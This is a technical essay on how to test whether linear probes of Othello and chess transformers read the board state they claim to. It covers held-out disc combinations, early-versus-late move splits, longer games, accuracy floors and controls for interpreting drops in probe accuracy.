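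Baldwin also replaced the entire activation vector with one calculated from the probe's weights and a board from a different game. Over roughly 28,000 replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the edit came after layer 4 or 5. The boards were ordinary, but they no longer matched the list of moves in the network's input.

None of these experiments measures a probe's accuracy on unusual boards. The researcher either edits the activations until the probe's output matches the desired board or calculates the edited activations from the probe's own weights, so only the model's predicted moves, and not the probe's agreement with the new board, are an independent result.

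### Holding out a combination of discs

Like a shared-weight probe, a standard probe for D3 could rely partly on the discs on C3 and E3. This would improve its score on ordinary test games, including on boards absent from the fitting data. To detect this reliance, a researcher can remove from the fitting data every position in which C3 and E3 hold discs of one colour and D3 holds a disc of the other, then score the probe on the removed positions.

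Let *c*, *d* and *e* be the states of C3, D3 and E3, with +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Suppose the probe decides between "mine" and "yours" on D3 from the sign of

*ad* + *b*(*c* + *e*),

where *a* and *b* are positive. In the fitting positions where all three squares are full, either all three discs match, or *c* and *e* differ and cancel out. The probe gets D3 right in both cases, however much it relies on the neighbours. In the held-out positions, *c* and *e* both equal −*d*, so the sum is

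(*a* − 2*b*)*d*.

The probe now classifies every disc on D3 correctly if *a* is greater than 2*b*, and incorrectly if *a* is less than 2*b*.

The held-out pattern is the same whether the discs are labelled black and white or mine and yours, so the researcher can test both targets on the same positions. If the pattern covers only two squares, such as C3 and D3, removing every position in which they hold discs of different colours leaves them with identical labels whenever both are full. The fitting data then do little to make the probe use D3 rather than C3. The researcher can avoid this by removing only the positions with "mine" on C3 and "yours" on D3.

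Removing a combination also makes the shortcut more reliable in the fitting data, because D3 then always matches C3 and E3 when those two match each other. This isn't true in the full data, so a probe may rely on the neighbours only because of the exclusion. As a control, the researcher should fit a second probe on the same number of positions with the pattern left in, and score it on the same test positions. If only the first probe fails, the activations contain the state of D3 and the exclusion caused the failure.

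The board has 168 straight lines of three neighbouring squares, so the researcher can repeat the test on many of them and should choose which ones before seeing any scores. The test cannot detect when a target follows from who placed each disc, or from any other regularity that doesn't involve neighbouring squares.

No study appears to have run this test on a board-state probe, but Baldwin found a sign of the problem. In one position, changing the corner disc on A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves. But according to the probe, the edit also turned B2 black, and the network then gave too little probability to B4, which was still legal. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, as those for neighbouring squares tended to.

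Baldwin could not tell whether the network stores A1 and B2 along overlapping directions or whether the probe had learned to use B2 as a weak clue to A1. Refitting the probe on a sample of positions in which B2's state does not help predict A1's would help distinguish the two explanations. If the overlap disappeared, it would have come from the probing dataset.

In another experiment, Baldwin trained a network on generated games in which a player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. A probe identified which of the four corners the player favoured with 99% accuracy. But a similar probe reached 93% on the network trained only on ordinary random games, in which no corner was favoured. Discs pile up near the favoured corner, so a probe can easily infer the preference from a network's representation of the board.

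The network trained on the corner games chose legal moves 99.8% of the time in games like those it was trained on, and 98.6% of the time in ordinary random games. Baldwin says that board probes on this network were accurate, but reports no score for a probe fitted on the corner games and tested on ordinary ones.

### Does Othello-GPT use local rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to test combinations. It argues that Othello-GPT computes the board state by combining many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board.

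One of these rules operates in the first two layers. When a player has played A4, and B4 and C4 are full, the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs beside it. But the rule depends only on whether B4 and C4 are full, not on who owns them, so it also fires when one of them is "mine". The network then doesn't find the correct state of B4 and C4 until later layers.

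If the network works this way, a mine/yours probe could be less accurate where several local rules conflict, even if mine/yours is the right target. Such errors should be more common in early layers. A combination test should therefore report accuracy at every layer, and it could include positions where a known rule gives the wrong result.

The later stages of the network also contain local detectors. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found 610 neurons whose responses each matched almost exactly one or more patterns for a single move. Neurons in three of the layers matched 75% of the patterns this closely. Switching off the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move, but only by 1.5% on average.

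These detectors are weaker evidence of rough guesswork than the A4 rule, because a complete list of the patterns that make each move legal is the rule of the game written out square by square. A reader commenting on the post similarly argues that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which could look like a collection of unrelated rules if a machine ran them all at once.

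Another commenter notes that the network can't start from the finished board of an earlier move, because that board becomes available in too late a layer. A network with eight layers may have to do some partial or provisional calculation. jylin04 and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

The network made few errors on the missing opening and the unreachable boards, which shows that its local rules, if that is what they are, combine well. The average accuracy of mine/yours probes is high enough that frequent mistakes are unlikely, but the probes could still be much less accurate on rare combinations without affecting that average.

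### Chess pieces that have not moved

Early in a game, a probe can place most chess pieces correctly from the move number alone. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes pieces on their starting squares from its score, along with empty squares.

The measure of performance was F1, which combines the share of reported pieces that are correct with the share of actual pieces found, and equals 1 when there are no errors. The comparison was between a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary, which splits activations into thousands of features without using labels. Excluding the starting squares lowered the linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. For a dictionary trained on the first layer, where the network has computed very little of the board, it lowered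 F1 from 0.52 to 0.01.

The probe's high score therefore didn't depend on unmoved pieces. But some easy cases remain, since a knight that has moved once is often on one of a few standard squares. A linear probe on a network with random weights still scored 0.26.

The same study fitted probes for facts that involve several pieces:

| What the linear probe predicts | F1, trained network | F1, random weights |
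|---|---|---|
| Pieces on squares | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| The player can still castle in some later move | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The player attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece can't move without exposing its king (a pin) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for castling is not very impressive, because the written moves show when a player has castled and the move number helps with the rest. The probes for forks and pins score lower but reveal more about the trained network. They also show that a combination of pieces can be hard to read even when each square can be read accurately. The network may still have the information, since a linear probe can't combine the states of several squares into a pin by itself.

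### Chess after random openings

Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks on unfamiliar positions by starting games with random legal moves. After each opening, their next-token Lichess network played Black against an opponent that always made legal moves. The network failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end of the game. The table shows the share of 1,000 games in which it failed, for four ways of choosing the opponent's moves.

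| Opponent's move | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The network's own favourite | about 29% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Chosen to make the board probe wrong | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The failure rate rose with the length of the random opening, regardless of how the opponent moved. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had not learned the general rules of chess and had seemed reliable because ordinary play kept it in familiar positions. With longer openings, the contest also starts later in the game, so unfamiliar configurations may not explain the whole increase.

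These failures of the network don't show whether the probe failed too. For games that began with ordinary openings and were played against the opponent designed to mislead the probe, Balogh and Jelasity checked the network's illegal moves against the board decoded by their black/white probe. Only 19% of these moves would have been legal on the decoded board. (The paper's text describes this share the other way round, but only the description in the table's caption fits the paper's conclusion.) The 19% is imprecise because this opponent made the network fail in only about 60 games. For the network trained on 10 million random games, which failed much more often, the share was 14%.

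Balogh and Jelasity see this as evidence that the probe's board has little influence on the network's moves. But the network may have represented the pieces correctly and misapplied the rules. Many of the errors they recorded were of this kind, such as moving a piece that couldn't move because of a check. They also probed only the last layer, where the network may no longer need the board to choose a move. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers.

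A researcher could test a chess probe's target on new configurations by fitting the probe on human games, freezing it, and scoring it after random openings of each length. The score should exclude pieces on their starting squares, because a random opening leaves some of them in place. Comparing the results with scores on human-game positions at the same move number would separate the effect of the unfamiliar configuration from that of the stage of the game.

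## Testing on later moves and longer games

A researcher can also hold out a stage of the game by fitting a probe on early moves and testing it on later ones. If the later moves fall within the length of the network's training games, the result can be evidence about the probe and its target. Testing on sequences longer than any training game is different, because the network itself may fail on them.

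Probes of Othello-GPT can be tested on later moves but not on longer games, because the model's training games already run to the maximum length. Testing on longer games requires a network trained on shortened Othello games, or a different game such as chess.

### The mix of labels changes during a game

After *t* moves, an Othello board has 60 − *t* empty squares and 4 + *t* discs. If a probe identifies every empty square and gets a share *a* of the discs right, its overall accuracy is

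*A*(*t*) = [(60 − *t*) + *a*(4 + *t*)] / 64.

| Moves played | Empty squares | Overall accuracy, *a* = 50% | Overall accuracy, *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| 30 | 47% | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | 16% | 58% | 92% |

The overall accuracy of a probe that guesses the owner of every disc therefore falls 31 points between moves 10 and 50, although the probe reads the board equally well throughout. Constant overall accuracy can be just as misleading. If all the errors are on discs, 95% overall accuracy means that 77% of discs are correct after move 10 and 94% after move 50.

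Researchers should report accuracy on occupied squares separately for each move. A single average over all discs gives late positions more weight, because a position after move 50 has almost four times as many discs as one after move 10. Cao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they studied how single flips change the activations. They considered move number the strongest nuisance variable, so they drew 40 examples from each of 25 move numbers.

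In chess, by contrast, captures leave more squares empty as the game goes on. Suppose a probe gets every empty square right. If it also gets 92% of the pieces right with 32 on the board, its overall accuracy is 96%. With 10 pieces left, its overall accuracy rises to 97% even if it gets only 80% of them right.

Balogh and Jelasity found this pattern in their chess probes. Accuracy on pieces fell as games went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty. Even the 91.8% average accuracy on pieces for their next-token Lichess network doesn't show how much worse the probe was late in the game. Giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times as much weight during fitting helped only slightly.

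The decline could occur even if the network still represents the pieces accurately. Early positions are easier because many pieces haven't moved, and the Lichess games average only 70 moves, so the probe has fewer late positions to learn from. When Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe together with the network, the probe got 99.99% of pieces right on average. A linear probe can therefore decode late positions if training has shaped the activations for that purpose.

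### How long a square has kept its state

Li and colleagues sorted the validation data for their nonlinear black/white probes by how many moves each square had been in its current state. For probes with a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy was highest on squares that had kept their state for some time, and lower on squares that had changed recently or had kept their state for very long. They interpret this as uncertainty around each change, followed later by forgetting.

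But a square can only have kept its state for 40 moves if at least 40 moves have been played, so the apparent forgetting could be a general loss of accuracy late in the game. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing squares of different ages at the same move number, and squares of the same age at different move numbers.

The lower accuracy on recent changes may depend on the layer. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to detect which discs had flipped on the latest move. The probes' F1 score rose from 0.75 in the earliest activations to a peak of 0.97 in later layers. So the network represents recent flips, but it needs several layers to compute them.

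### Legal moves before the full board

If Othello-GPT always worked out the whole board before choosing a move, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding two layers for each position:

- the first layer where the mine/yours probe got all 64 squares right;
- the first layer where the top *N* predicted moves were exactly the *N* legal ones, when they applied the network's final output step to that layer's activations.

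From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, no layer gave a perfect board.

Part of this trend could come from the growing number of discs. Suppose the probe gets all empty squares and 99% of discs right, with independent errors. Its chance of getting the whole board right is 0.99¹⁴ = 87% after move 10, but 0.99⁵⁴ = 58% after move 50. Nanda and colleagues also tried requiring only 90% of the board, or 58 squares, which is also harder late in the game. A probe that gets all the empty squares right must also get 8 of 14 discs right after move 10, and 48 of 54 after move 50. Their third version required only the smallest set of squares that makes each legal move playable. The trend remained, so the number of discs probably isn't the whole explanation.

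As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may then find legal moves from simpler features, such as whether one player's discs surround an empty square.

However, the network still uses the encoded board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited the encoded board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predicted moves averaged 0.112 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They propose that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones.

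They leave open why their mine/yours probe became less accurate near the end of the game. Perhaps the network doesn't compute the whole board because it can find legal moves without it. Or perhaps it struggles to compute the board, and so learned a simpler way to find legal moves.

A target selected on early moves could score worse on late ones even if it is the right target. The best layer may also change during the game. And a search on early moves could miss a feature that the network uses only later, so the search is worth repeating on late moves.

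The network's own predictions give little sign of a breakdown late in the game. Cao and colleagues report that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58. Their main text describes this as the probability at each move, but their appendix explains that it accumulates over the game. Spread evenly over 58 moves, it is only about 0.13% per move. (This leaves out positions where a player has to pass. When the researchers let the network play out 1,000 games, 11.5% contained an illegal move.)

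Accuracy may be lower early in the game. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes an Othello network trained on human games and tested on 1,000 random games cut to different lengths. The network predicted a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves.

### An early-to-late split for Othello

To test whether a target chosen on early moves still works later, a researcher could proceed as follows:

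1. Divide the games into fitting, selection and test sets.
2. For each candidate target, fit a probe on moves 1 to 30 of the fitting games. Choose the target and layer on the same moves of the selection games.
3. Freeze the chosen probe and score it on discs in the test games, separately for each move from 1 to 59.
4. Fit a control probe for the same target and layer on moves 31 to 59 of the fitting games, and score it on the same late test positions.

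As in the cross-source experiment, the control helps show whether a low score comes from the early probe's weights or from the network. The researcher should fit the control at every layer if the best layer might have changed.

On average, 70% of squares are empty over moves 1 to 30, but only 23% over moves 31 to 59, so the early probe may learn to favour "empty". The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing only the scores for "mine" and "yours" on occupied squares. Corners and edges also hold few discs early on, so for a fair comparison both probes should have the same number of examples of each label on each square.

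The network also adds a learned vector for each position in the list of moves, and the early probe was trained without the vectors for late moves. These vectors could shift all the probe's scores towards "mine" or "yours" even if the direction separating the two has not changed. If "mine" discs still score higher than "yours" discs at the same move, the direction still separates them and only the threshold is wrong.

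### Which targets the split can separate

The table shows where three other targets disagree with mine/yours, assuming that nobody passes.

| Other target | Disagreement on moves 1–30 | Disagreement on moves 31–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine/yours up to move 40, then black/white | None | All discs after move 40 when White is to move (38% of all discs in these positions) |
| Whether the player to move placed the disc | Discs that have flipped an odd number of times | The same, probably a larger share |
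| Black/white | All discs when White is to move | All discs when White is to move |

The split is most useful for targets whose rule changes with the move number. The first target in the table has the same labels as mine/yours up to move 30, so training on early moves gives the same probe for both. If the network encodes mine/yours throughout, that probe will fail on the changing target only on White's turns after move 40. A test across turns can also expose this target.

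Many other targets have the same labels as mine/yours on early moves. Of the 2⁵⁹ ways to swap the colours by move number, 2²⁹ (about 537 million) agree with mine/yours on the first 30 moves. The researcher therefore has to state the full rule before looking at the scores on late moves.

A placement target, which records who placed each disc and ignores flips, looks best at the start of the game. After two moves, both placed discs still belong to the players who placed them. The third move can be the first to flip one of these, as when Black opens at C4, White replies at C3, and Black then plays C2. A search limited to the first few moves could therefore choose a placement target, and testing on later moves would reveal the mistake if discs have flipped often enough.

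The split does little to separate black/white from mine/yours, because the two labelings differ in the same way throughout the game. It can help separate the timestep and player-to-move definitions of "mine" if passes are more common late in the game. Replaying each game, as Cao and colleagues do, shows whose turn it is.

### Beyond the length of the training games

Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from their chess training sets. Many of their networks suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves rather than the move played. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these networks have no representation of the board that is independent of the length of the game.

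The failure could also come from how the networks encode position in the sequence. Their GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each sequence position, and training on games of up to 150 moves leaves the later vectors untrained. Those vectors could disrupt the networks' predictions even if the networks could otherwise track the board.

Balogh and Jelasity's results with another architecture, LLaMA, support this explanation. LLaMA encodes position by rotating the vectors that its attention heads compare, instead of learning a separate vector for each position. Some of the LLaMA networks could predict legal moves beyond move 150, although they were still biased towards that length and made most of their errors before move 150.

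Failure rates also depend on how many games get that far. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, the next-token Lichess network failed in 10.7% of games, while the network trained on the same games to predict all legal moves failed in 91.4%. After the ten-move openings, the next-token network's games lasted only 50 moves on average, compared with 132 for the other network. The next-token network had learned to imitate human play and probably won many games long before the limit, so its lower failure rate is not good evidence that it handles long games better.

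Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, separate the effects of longer games and unfamiliar play. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete state of the game after every move, so their test needs no probe. They tested the networks on new human games, random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, and random games at their original, longer lengths.

One of the largest networks tested, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, got at least 99.95% of states right in human games and 98.71% in the shortened random games, but only 61.19% in full-length random games. It fell from second best of four designs to worst, so a test on shortened games would have missed its main weakness.

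But a state counts as correct in these scores only if all 75 of its labels are right, including the move number. Long games contain move numbers that are rare in the training data, so some of the 38-point fall may come from errors on the move number instead of the pieces.

A researcher could make the same comparison for a chess probe. They should fit the probe on human games within the training length, then test it on random games before and after that length. A control probe fitted on other random games beyond that length would show whether a linear probe can still read the board there. The researcher should also report how often the network predicts a legal move at each length, and preferably use an architecture without a separate learned vector for each position in the input sequence.

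## Reading a drop in accuracy and combining the splits

A lower score on held-out data has several possible explanations, each with its own control, and the score alone can't distinguish them. The target may have been an artifact of the games used in the search. The target may be right, but the probe's weights may suit only the games they were fitted on. The network may no longer encode the board state, which leaves nothing for any probe to find. Or the new data may contain a different mix of labels, or labels that are harder to guess.

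| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The target was an artifact | Score rival targets on the same held-out rows | A rival does well where the chosen target fails |
| The weights suit only the old data | Refit the probe for the same target with new data included | The refitted probe recovers the lost accuracy |
| The network lost track of the board | Measure the network's legal-move rate on the same positions | Illegal predictions become more common, and refitted probes fail for every target |
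| The label mix or the floor changed | Recompute the floor on the new data | The floor moves along with the probe's score |

A drop in accuracy can have more than one cause, so a researcher should run all four controls even if the first one seems to explain it.

### Running the controls

The easiest control is to compare the frozen probe's predictions with the labels of alternative targets, which requires no further training. This works best when the probe scores far below chance, because a probe that had only lost its signal would score near chance.

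Garg found an example in Marks and Tegmark's probes for whether a statement is true. A classifier given only the wording was 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, it got every one wrong, because the cues it had learned now went with the opposite answer. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right on the same test. Reversing its answers would make it 93% accurate, so the activations do separate these statements, but by something other than truth.

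Refitting needs more care than it seems to. Suppose a colour probe fitted on Black's turns fails on White's turns. If the researcher refits it on White's turns alone, it will work again, because within one player's turns "black" and "white" are just other names for "mine" and "yours". The recovery would suggest that the old weights were too narrow, when the real problem is the target. The researcher should therefore refit the probe twice, once on the new data alone and once on an equal mixture of old and new data:

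- If both refitted probes succeed, the original weights were too narrow.
- If only the probe fitted on the new data succeeds, the labels probably relate to the activations in one way in the old data and in another way in the new data. This is a strong sign that the target is wrong.
- If neither succeeds, a linear probe can't read the label from these activations, and the researcher should look at the network.

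A refitted probe can also pick up an artifact of the new data, so its score needs to beat the floor there.

The legal-move rate is a convenient check on the network, but a coarse one. Balogh and Jelasity trained three next-token networks on random chess games, and their legal-move rates and probe scores changed on very different scales:

| Training games | Legal moves | Probe accuracy on pieces |
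|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 60% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 79% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 88% |

The last two networks differ by less than one percentage point in legal-move rate but by almost ten in probe accuracy. Because they are separate networks, their probes may differ for other reasons, but a small fall in the legal-move rate doesn't rule out a large loss of information about the board.

A stricter check for Othello is to compare the network's top *N* predictions with all *N* legal moves, as Li and colleagues did for edited boards. Finding every legal move requires more information about the board than finding one. The researcher should also compare the result with random guesses among the empty squares, since the share of those squares that are legal moves changes during a game.

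### When the data change and the probe does not

Normalising by the floor can remove the effect of the label mix completely. Let *D* be the share of squares that hold discs. Suppose a probe and a classifier based on simple features both recognise every empty square, and get shares *a* and *b* of the discs right. The probe's score is 1 − (1 − *a*)*D* and the floor is 1 − (1 − *b*)*D*. With a ceiling of 1, the share of headroom recovered is

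*U* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

which does not depend on *D*. The table uses *a* = 90% and *b* = 65%, which is close to the accuracy on discs of Garg's classifier with placement features.

| Moves played | Probe | Floor | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 92.3% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 91.6% | 70.5% | 0.71 |

The probe's score falls by six points even though it reads discs equally well at both stages. In real games *b* would change too, since discs flip more often as the game goes on, so the researcher has to estimate the floor separately for each stage.

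Garg showed the same problem outside board games, on a task where he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. He trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which means estimating one underlying effect from the results of many studies. For each of 32 studies, the network receives an estimate *x*ᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², a measure of the study's noise. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network isn't given. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network must infer τ² from the spread of the results to estimate the effect well.

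The probe had to predict the logarithm of the total weight,

*T* = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

The floor is the best prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the best prediction from both the variances and the estimates. Garg then made the studies noisier, raising sampling error's share of the variance in a typical study from 31% to 71%. The table gives *R*², the share of variance explained, for the largest network.

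| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score suggests that the network's representation deteriorated. The network's own prediction error also rose twelvefold, which seems to confirm it. But on the noisier data, even a perfect predictor could explain only 47% of the variance, because the results of noisy studies reveal little about τ². The probe recovered about the same share of what was there to be found. (The shares vary by 0.06 to 0.08 between training runs, so the rise from 0.78 to 0.82 means only that there was no fall.)

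Subtracting the floor would not have corrected the mistake. When Garg used linear classifiers throughout, the gain from adding the activations to the simple features fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain was 95% of the headroom both times, although the gain alone would again make the representation look half as good.

The network may still be partly responsible for the drop in accuracy. Its error went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows τ². The ideal estimator's error must have risen about sixfold, which accounts for much of the twelvefold increase in the network's error. The remaining doubling could come from the network or from τ² becoming harder to infer. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², which would distinguish between these explanations. He also doesn't say whether he refitted the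 probes on the noisier data, so the experiment is better evidence about what the activations contain than about whether the old weights still worked.

In Othello, the moves always determine the board, so the ceiling cannot fall. Changing the games can alter the headroom only by changing the floor. This makes Othello results easier to interpret than those of a meta-analysis, but a researcher can't blame a low score on missing information in the moves.

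### Passing for the wrong reason

A target can also pass a held-out test without deserving to. One way is for the artifact to hold in both datasets. Garg found this in a study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes infer a user's age, gender and other attributes from a chatbot's activations. The conversations came from two language models playing users with given attributes. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of one model's conversations and tested it on the other's:

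| Attribute | Guessing the commonest label | Wording, tested on the other model's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 90% |

A probe that relied entirely on wording could thus survive a change of source well. But in another of Garg's tests of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, a wording classifier trained on the number statements fell to 49% on statements about Spanish–English translation, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. This change of data removed the wording cue, so the probes' success is much stronger evidence that they did not rely on it. The simple classifier's score on a split shows how demanding that split is.

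A probe can also pass by decoding information that the network doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity looked for this in their chess networks by computing two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the board probe's error. The other is the direction that would most increase the network's next-token prediction error. If the network used the board in the form the probe decodes, one might expect the two directions to be similar.

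They were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034 over 10,000 games for each of the 24 networks. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations. Their joint training results also support this. On the Lichess games, training the network together with a board probe made the board much easier to read but did not make the network's moves more reliable. Its legal-move rate was 99.83%, compared with 99.85% without joint training.

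The gradients are weaker evidence than they look, for several reasons. A probe with 13 labels for each of 64 squares can use up to 64 × 12 = 768 independent directions, and the activations have only 768 dimensions. The probe may therefore cover most of the space, in which case the network's predictions cannot avoid it. The gradients compare only the particular errors that the probe and the network make in each position. For a network that imitates human players and almost always moves legally, most of the prediction error concerns which legal move the human chose. (This objection doesn't apply to the networks trained to predict all legal moves, whose gradients were just as close to perpendicular.)

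The choice of layer is a more serious problem. Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations of an eight-layer Othello network one layer at a time. They took a game, chose two possible next moves, and changed the activations after one move so that the probe would output the board that follows the other. If the network uses the board, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the other move. The edit worked mostly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although a linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. They suggest that the network completes the board by the middle layers and has already used it by the final layers.

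A test of only the last layer would thus have found the board unused in Othello-GPT too. Whether the middle layers use the board in chess is still unknown. Balogh and Jelasity's result shows only that, at the point where they measured, correcting the probe's errors would do little to correct the network's errors.

In Othello, there is strong evidence that the network uses the board state that probes find. When Nanda and colleagues added the mine/yours direction for one square in every layer, the average number of errors in the predicted moves, judged against the edited board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Subtracting a "just flipped" direction from a disc that had flipped on the latest move reduced them from 1.69 to 0.49. This last result helps test whether the network represents only who placed each disc, because the edit should not affect the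 predictions of a network that does.

But some Othello networks contain a board that they don't use. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks, and their edits to the board in these networks failed, even though a linear probe could read it about as accurately as in the first layer of the large network (90.8%). This is well above the placement floor of 81% that Garg measured for mine/yours, so comparing the probe's accuracy with that floor would not have shown that the board was unused. Hazineh and colleagues' network with four layers and one attention head did use the board.

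Adding the same direction on both players' turns could also help show whether the network encodes colour or mine/yours. If it encodes mine/yours, adding the "mine" direction should change a white disc to black on Black's turns and a black disc to white on White's turns. A colour direction would push towards the same colour on both players' turns.

### Four targets against the splits

Simple algebra predicts how different targets should fare in these tests. As before, let *c* be a disc's colour, *p* the player to move, and *r* = *cp* the label relative to that player. Let *k* be the number of passes so far and *f* the number of times the disc has flipped. All four targets in question equal *r* multiplied by a sign:

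| Target | Label for a disc | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute colour | *c* = *rp* | *p* |
| Relative by timestep | *r*(−1)^*k* | (−1)^*k* |
| Relative by player to move | *r* | always +1 |
| Placement without flips | *r*(−1)^*f* | (−1)^*f* |

For the four starting discs, which nobody placed, the placement target uses their original colour.

Suppose the network linearly encodes *r* and occupancy, and nothing else that helps predict these labels. If the sign is constant in the fitting data, a linear probe gets every disc right when the test data has the same sign and every disc wrong when it has the opposite sign. If both signs are equally common in the fitting data, the probe can only guess.

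The next table gives the predicted results on discs. The predictions assume that nobody passes, except in the row about passes, and that the probes are fitted on both players' turns unless otherwise noted. For the corner row, the researcher chooses the target on corners and then fits new probes inside the board.

| Split | Absolute colour | Relative by timestep | Relative by player | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
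| New games of the same kind | Fails, about 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails, at most about 65% |
| Fit on Black's turns, test on White's | Fails, 0% | Passes | Passes | Fails, at most about 65% |
| Fit without passes, test after one pass | Fails, about 50% | Fails, 0% | Passes | Fails, no reversal |
| Fit on synthetic games, test on championship games | Fails, about 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails, by an amount that depends on how often discs flip |
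| Choose on corners, test inside | Fails on both | Passes | Passes | Perfect on corners, fails inside |
| Fit on moves 1–30, test on moves 31–59 | Fails, about 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails, probably more often on late moves |
| Test only on discs that have flipped an odd number of times | Fails, about 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails, 0% |

The 65% is the accuracy of Garg's placement classifier on discs, so a probe that reads *r* should match the placement label at most about 65% of the time. The 0% in the last row assumes that, on every square, an even number of flips is more common than an odd number. On any square where this is not true, the probe would learn the reversed label.

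Of these four targets, the ordinary test already rules out absolute colour and placement, and only the test after a pass separates the two relative targets. If the network encodes the board by timestep instead, the two relative targets swap results in the row for that test. The other splits matter for targets that mix these rules, such as one that switches from mine/yours to colour late in the game, and for artifacts nobody has thought of.

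A probe with a hidden layer can multiply *r* by *p*, so the ordinary test loses most of its power against absolute colour. Fitting on Black's turns alone still works, because *p* is constant there and the fit doesn't push even a nonlinear probe to learn the product.

The assumption that the network encodes nothing else is probably wrong for placement. In the eight-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues, nearly all of the attention in layers 3 and 4 came from heads that attend to one player's moves, so the activations there may well encode who placed each disc. If so, a placement probe would pass every row in the table by reading information the network does encode, though not the current board. The researcher would need the edits described above to learn whether the network uses placement or the current board to choose its moves.

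Suppose (with invented figures) that a timestep probe gets 99% of discs right in games without passes and 1% right after one pass. The same predictions would be 99% correct if scored against the player-to-move labels. A probe refitted only on positions after a pass would succeed, while one refitted on an equal mixture would get about half of the discs right. The network has not lost track of the board, because the moves it predicts are still usually legal after a pass, as Garg found. A change in the mix of labels could not make a working probe wrong about nearly every disc. Together, these results would show that the probe follows the player to move.

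### A procedure for testing a searched target

A researcher who plans to search for a target could proceed as follows:

1. Build the test sets before proposing any targets. For each split, record which games, positions and squares it contains, and which score would count as a failure.
2. Choose the simple features that define the floor. Garg recommends doing this before looking at any probe scores, and using several nested sets of features where no single choice is obvious.
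3. Write each candidate target as a rule that labels any square after any list of moves, and keep a record of every rule tried.
4. Fit the probes on one set of games, and choose the target, layer and type of probe on another.
5. Freeze the chosen probe and score it once on all the test sets, together with the rival targets. Report accuracy on discs separately for each move number.
6. If the score falls on any split, run the four controls.
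7. Report the selection scores of all the candidates, including those abandoned early.

The researcher should check that each test set contains enough of the positions it is meant to test. In Garg's 1,000 random games, the network made only 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions, and 1.33% of its predictions after a pass were illegal, so at most about 2,600 positions, or less than 5% of the total, came after a pass. A test of the two relative targets needs games chosen because they contain a pass.

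To estimate the uncertainty of a score, the researcher should draw whole games from the test set with replacement, as many as the set contains, then recompute the score and repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the interval. To compare two targets, the researcher should score both on the same resampled games each time and take the difference, because an unusually easy set of games raises both scores. Garg applied the same principle to places in New York City, resampling whole complexes instead of single places.

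A full record of the candidates lets readers judge how much the search could have inflated the winning score. It also shows whether the winner stood out or several other targets scored nearly as well. If the winner fails, any further search needs fresh test games. Synthetic games are easy to replace, but championship games are limited, so it makes sense to divide them into several test sets at the start and open only one at a time.
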